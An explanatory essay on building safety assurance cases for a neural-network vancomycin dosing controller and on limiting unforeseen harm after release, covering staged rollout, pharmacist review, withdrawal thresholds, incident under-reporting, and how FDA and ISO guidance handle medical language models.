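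In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023) built a safety case for an insulin controller that uses a neural network to predict glucose. They split the claim that the controller is "safe and effective" into two claims, that the dosing is safe if the predictions are accurate and that the prediction network is safe and effective. For the network, they analysed the training data and used formal verification to check properties such as insulin lowering glucose. They did not develop the claim that the network works safely once it is part of the whole system, so their top claim lacks full support. Readers can see this gap in the diagram, and making such gaps visible is a large part of the value of a safety case.

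The same approach works for the vancomycin controller. Let the top claim be that, for adults with a bloodstream infection on one named ward, the controller's overall residual risk is acceptable given its benefits. That requires at least the following:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The network obeys the per-dose rule | Marabou's check | Patients with other constants, rounding on the real device, bugs in the solver |
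| The per-dose rule keeps the drug level below the ceiling | The theorem in Rocq | Patients who already have the drug in their blood |
| Patients follow the equation | Published models, which count against the claim | Drug given into a vein, kidneys that fail during treatment |
| All five inputs stay in range | Code can check this before every dose | Treatment for a patient who leaves the range |
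| The measured drug level is right | Laboratory quality checks, if the hospital supplies them | Measurement errors, samples with the wrong time |
| The patient gets each dose in full, on time and from no other source | Pump and prescription records, if the hospital supplies them | Doses given early, vancomycin from another ward |
| A level below the ceiling protects the kidneys | The 2020 guideline, which counts against the claim | A limit on daily exposure |
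| The doses are large enough to treat the infection | None | The whole claim |
| Staff still notice problems that the controller cannot detect | None | The whole claim |

The proof supports only the claims about the network and the per-dose rule. In AMLAS terms, it is strong evidence at the verification stage. The evidence at the data stage is much weaker, because all the training examples came from 50 simulated patients and a hand-written dosing rule. On this evidence, a hospital should reject the top claim.

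A manufacturer that wanted to complete the case should probably start with underdosing, because an untreated infection can kill and nobody has yet collected evidence on underdosing. The proof would still save work, since the manufacturer would not need to test whether the network satisfies the rule.

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and a tidy table can look complete when it isn't. This table includes the claim about staff only because an earlier example described a pharmacist who moved on to other work.

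### Limiting harm that nobody foresaw

No safety case can include evidence about a hazard its writers have never thought of, but a hospital can still limit how many patients such a hazard harms. The expected number is

patients treated per day × probability of harm × days until someone stops it.

Suppose a hidden fault harms 1 patient in 500, hospitals across a country start 200 patients a day on the controller, and it takes 90 days to discover the fault and withdraw the software. The fault would harm about 36 patients (200 × 90 × 1/500). Each of the measures below reduces at least one of these three numbers.

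Narrowing the intended use to exclude newborns, pregnant women and people on dialysis protects them from undiscovered hazards from the first day. But it doesn't help find those hazards, because a system produces no data about patients it never treats. The protection also fails if doctors ignore the limits, which can easily happen in a busy hospital. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring the share of real use that falls within the approved purpose, which would at least show whether users are drifting away from it.

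**Staged release.** Starting on one ward limits the number of patients at risk while staff look for problems. But staff on a ward that treats 300 patients a year have only a 45 per cent chance of seeing the 1-in-500 fault at least once in the first year. If they recognise only a tenth of the harm, the chance falls to 6 per cent. A second stage with 3,000 patients would raise these figures to more than 99 per cent and 45 per cent, but the fault would injure about six of those patients. Staged release is therefore a good way to catch common faults but not rare ones. It can also mislead if the first ward is unusually well staffed, or if the harm takes longer to appear than the stage lasts.

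**Human review.** Having a pharmacist approve each dose is the fastest safeguard, because the pharmacist can stop a strange dose before the patient receives it, whatever caused it. But review only catches errors that are visible in a single case, so it would miss a controller that gives everyone slightly too little vancomycin. Reviewers also become less careful when the software is usually right. A partial remedy is to have the pharmacist choose the dose for a random sample of patients before seeing the software's choice, and then compare the two.

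As a simple fallback, a hospital could switch from the controller to doses that a pharmacist calculates from the guideline whenever something seems wrong. This limits harm from both known and unknown faults, and for vancomycin it could take effect at the next dose, within 12 hours. But it doesn't protect against silent failures, because someone or something has to detect the problem first. The fallback may also share the controller's fault, since a pharmacist who works from the same mistimed blood samples will make the same mistake.

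This controller's fallback would have to be a full treatment plan, because patients can leave the verified range simply by recovering, and stopping the drug then could let the infection return. The hospital would also have to keep enough pharmacists who regularly calculate doses themselves.

Incident reports can reveal almost any kind of hazard that staff can see, because a nurse can report something odd without knowing which rule it breaks. One report about unreliable sample times might have led the developer to add that hazard to its list. Reports can take hours to reveal a dramatic failure and years to reveal a harm that looks like the patient's disease. Reporting fails when nobody writes the reports or when nobody compares those from different hospitals.

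Withdrawing the software from use stops further harm from any fault in it, including one that nobody understands, but only once someone decides to withdraw it. Konrad and colleagues therefore want the thresholds for withdrawal and the name of the person who decides to be written down before release.

The threshold is hard to choose. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients a month, 15 per cent normally develop kidney injury, and the rule is to stop if 25 or more develop it in a month. The chance of a false alarm would be less than 1 per cent each month. But if a new fault raised the injury rate to 20 per cent, the chance of reaching the threshold in any month would be 13 per cent. On average the hospital would take almost eight months to stop, and by then about 38 more patients would have been injured than at the normal rate. With a lower threshold, the hospital would stop sooner but would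 also interrupt working treatment more often. Counting over several months, or pooling data from several hospitals, would detect a small rise more reliably.

### How much harm gets reported

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily. All of these reports depend on someone suspecting the device.

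Until 2019, an FDA programme called Alternative Summary Reporting kept many reports of harm from medical devices out of public view, according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025). The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device after release, but it says it has limited power to do so and lacks the resources to do much more. Few manufacturers seem to plan such studies themselves. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9.0 per cent of the documents for FDA-approved AI devices included a prospective study after release, though some companies may monitor their devices without mentioning it in those documents.

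These facts suggest that a lot of harm goes unrecorded, but they don't show how much. To measure that, a hospital would need a second, independent count. Suppose staff report 40 injuries involving an AI system, and a separate review of all patient records finds 50, of which staff had reported 10, or 20 per cent. If staff report the same share of all injuries, the true total is about 40/0.2 = 200.

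Even 200 may be too low. Obvious injuries are more likely to appear in both counts, which makes reporting look more complete than it is. Both counts can also miss deaths from underdosing, because the ward staff and the reviewer may each blame the infection.

Coleman and Pencina propose that hospitals using the same device share summary data, including data on malfunctions that harmed nobody. A hospital with unusually bad results would then stand out. The comparison might reveal local problems such as mistimed blood samples, but not a fault that affects every hospital equally.

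One recommendation for devices that change as they process new data is to repeat the manufacturer's original tests, at longer and longer intervals if the results stay stable. This would detect a device that has become worse, but not a hazard missing from the original tests. A fixed network like the vancomycin controller would pass every time. Reusing old tests is cheap, which matters to small hospitals, but it can't replace monitoring what happens to patients.

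### Whether this approach suits language models

ISO/TS 24971-2 does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI, so it excludes agents like those in the radiology simulation. NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" because language models are machine-learning models by the guidance's own definition, and some devices use one only to choose from a fixed set of answers. NSF also points out that the guidance assumes a limited range of outputs and a known right answer, which many language-model devices don't have.

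Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that problems begin at the first step of risk management, defining the intended use. They imagine a model that helps family doctors decide whether an X-ray suggests lung cancer. If a doctor instead asks it to rule out a lung abscess and it answers, it is being used in a way the manufacturer never assessed. Rewording the same question slightly might also change the answer.

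One proposal is for the manufacturer to work backwards, first studying who will use the model, what those users might ask and what side effects fine-tuning could have, and then using the results to define the intended use. This seems sensible, but a list of possible questions can have gaps, just as a list of hazards can.

Others would keep the hazard-based approach but apply it to narrower targets. Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators should authorise particular uses of a model rather than the model itself, because a model can be good at one task and poor at a very similar one. The radiology simulation partly supports this. Because it covered only three kinds of task, radiologists could identify dangerous errors in advance, such as recording a collapsed lung on the wrong side. This made the errors measurable but did not prevent them.

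The FDA is considering a different approach, set out in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposal as "competency-based". The discussion paper also suggests sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that idea in principle but calls for refinements. The FDA plans to issue draft guidance on these devices in the current fiscal year.

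Judging a model by its competence resembles the way societies license doctors. As Konrad and colleagues note, surgeons can operate without anyone having a theory of their brains. Patients rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring and the power to revoke a licence. But Onitiu and colleagues warn that answering exam questions is not the same as practising medicine, and that a model with good exam results may do worse with patients who don't fit the textbook. A model's blind spot can also affect every hospital that uses it on the same day, not just one surgeon's patients. A model's licence would therefore need closer monitoring and faster withdrawal than a doctor's.

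Much of the disagreement is about whether the manufacturer can keep people within the intended use. Ordinary hazard analysis is workable if the software allows only three radiology tasks. But if the same model accepts free text, its real uses depend on what people type, and the best evidence of those uses is a log that doesn't exist until after release.
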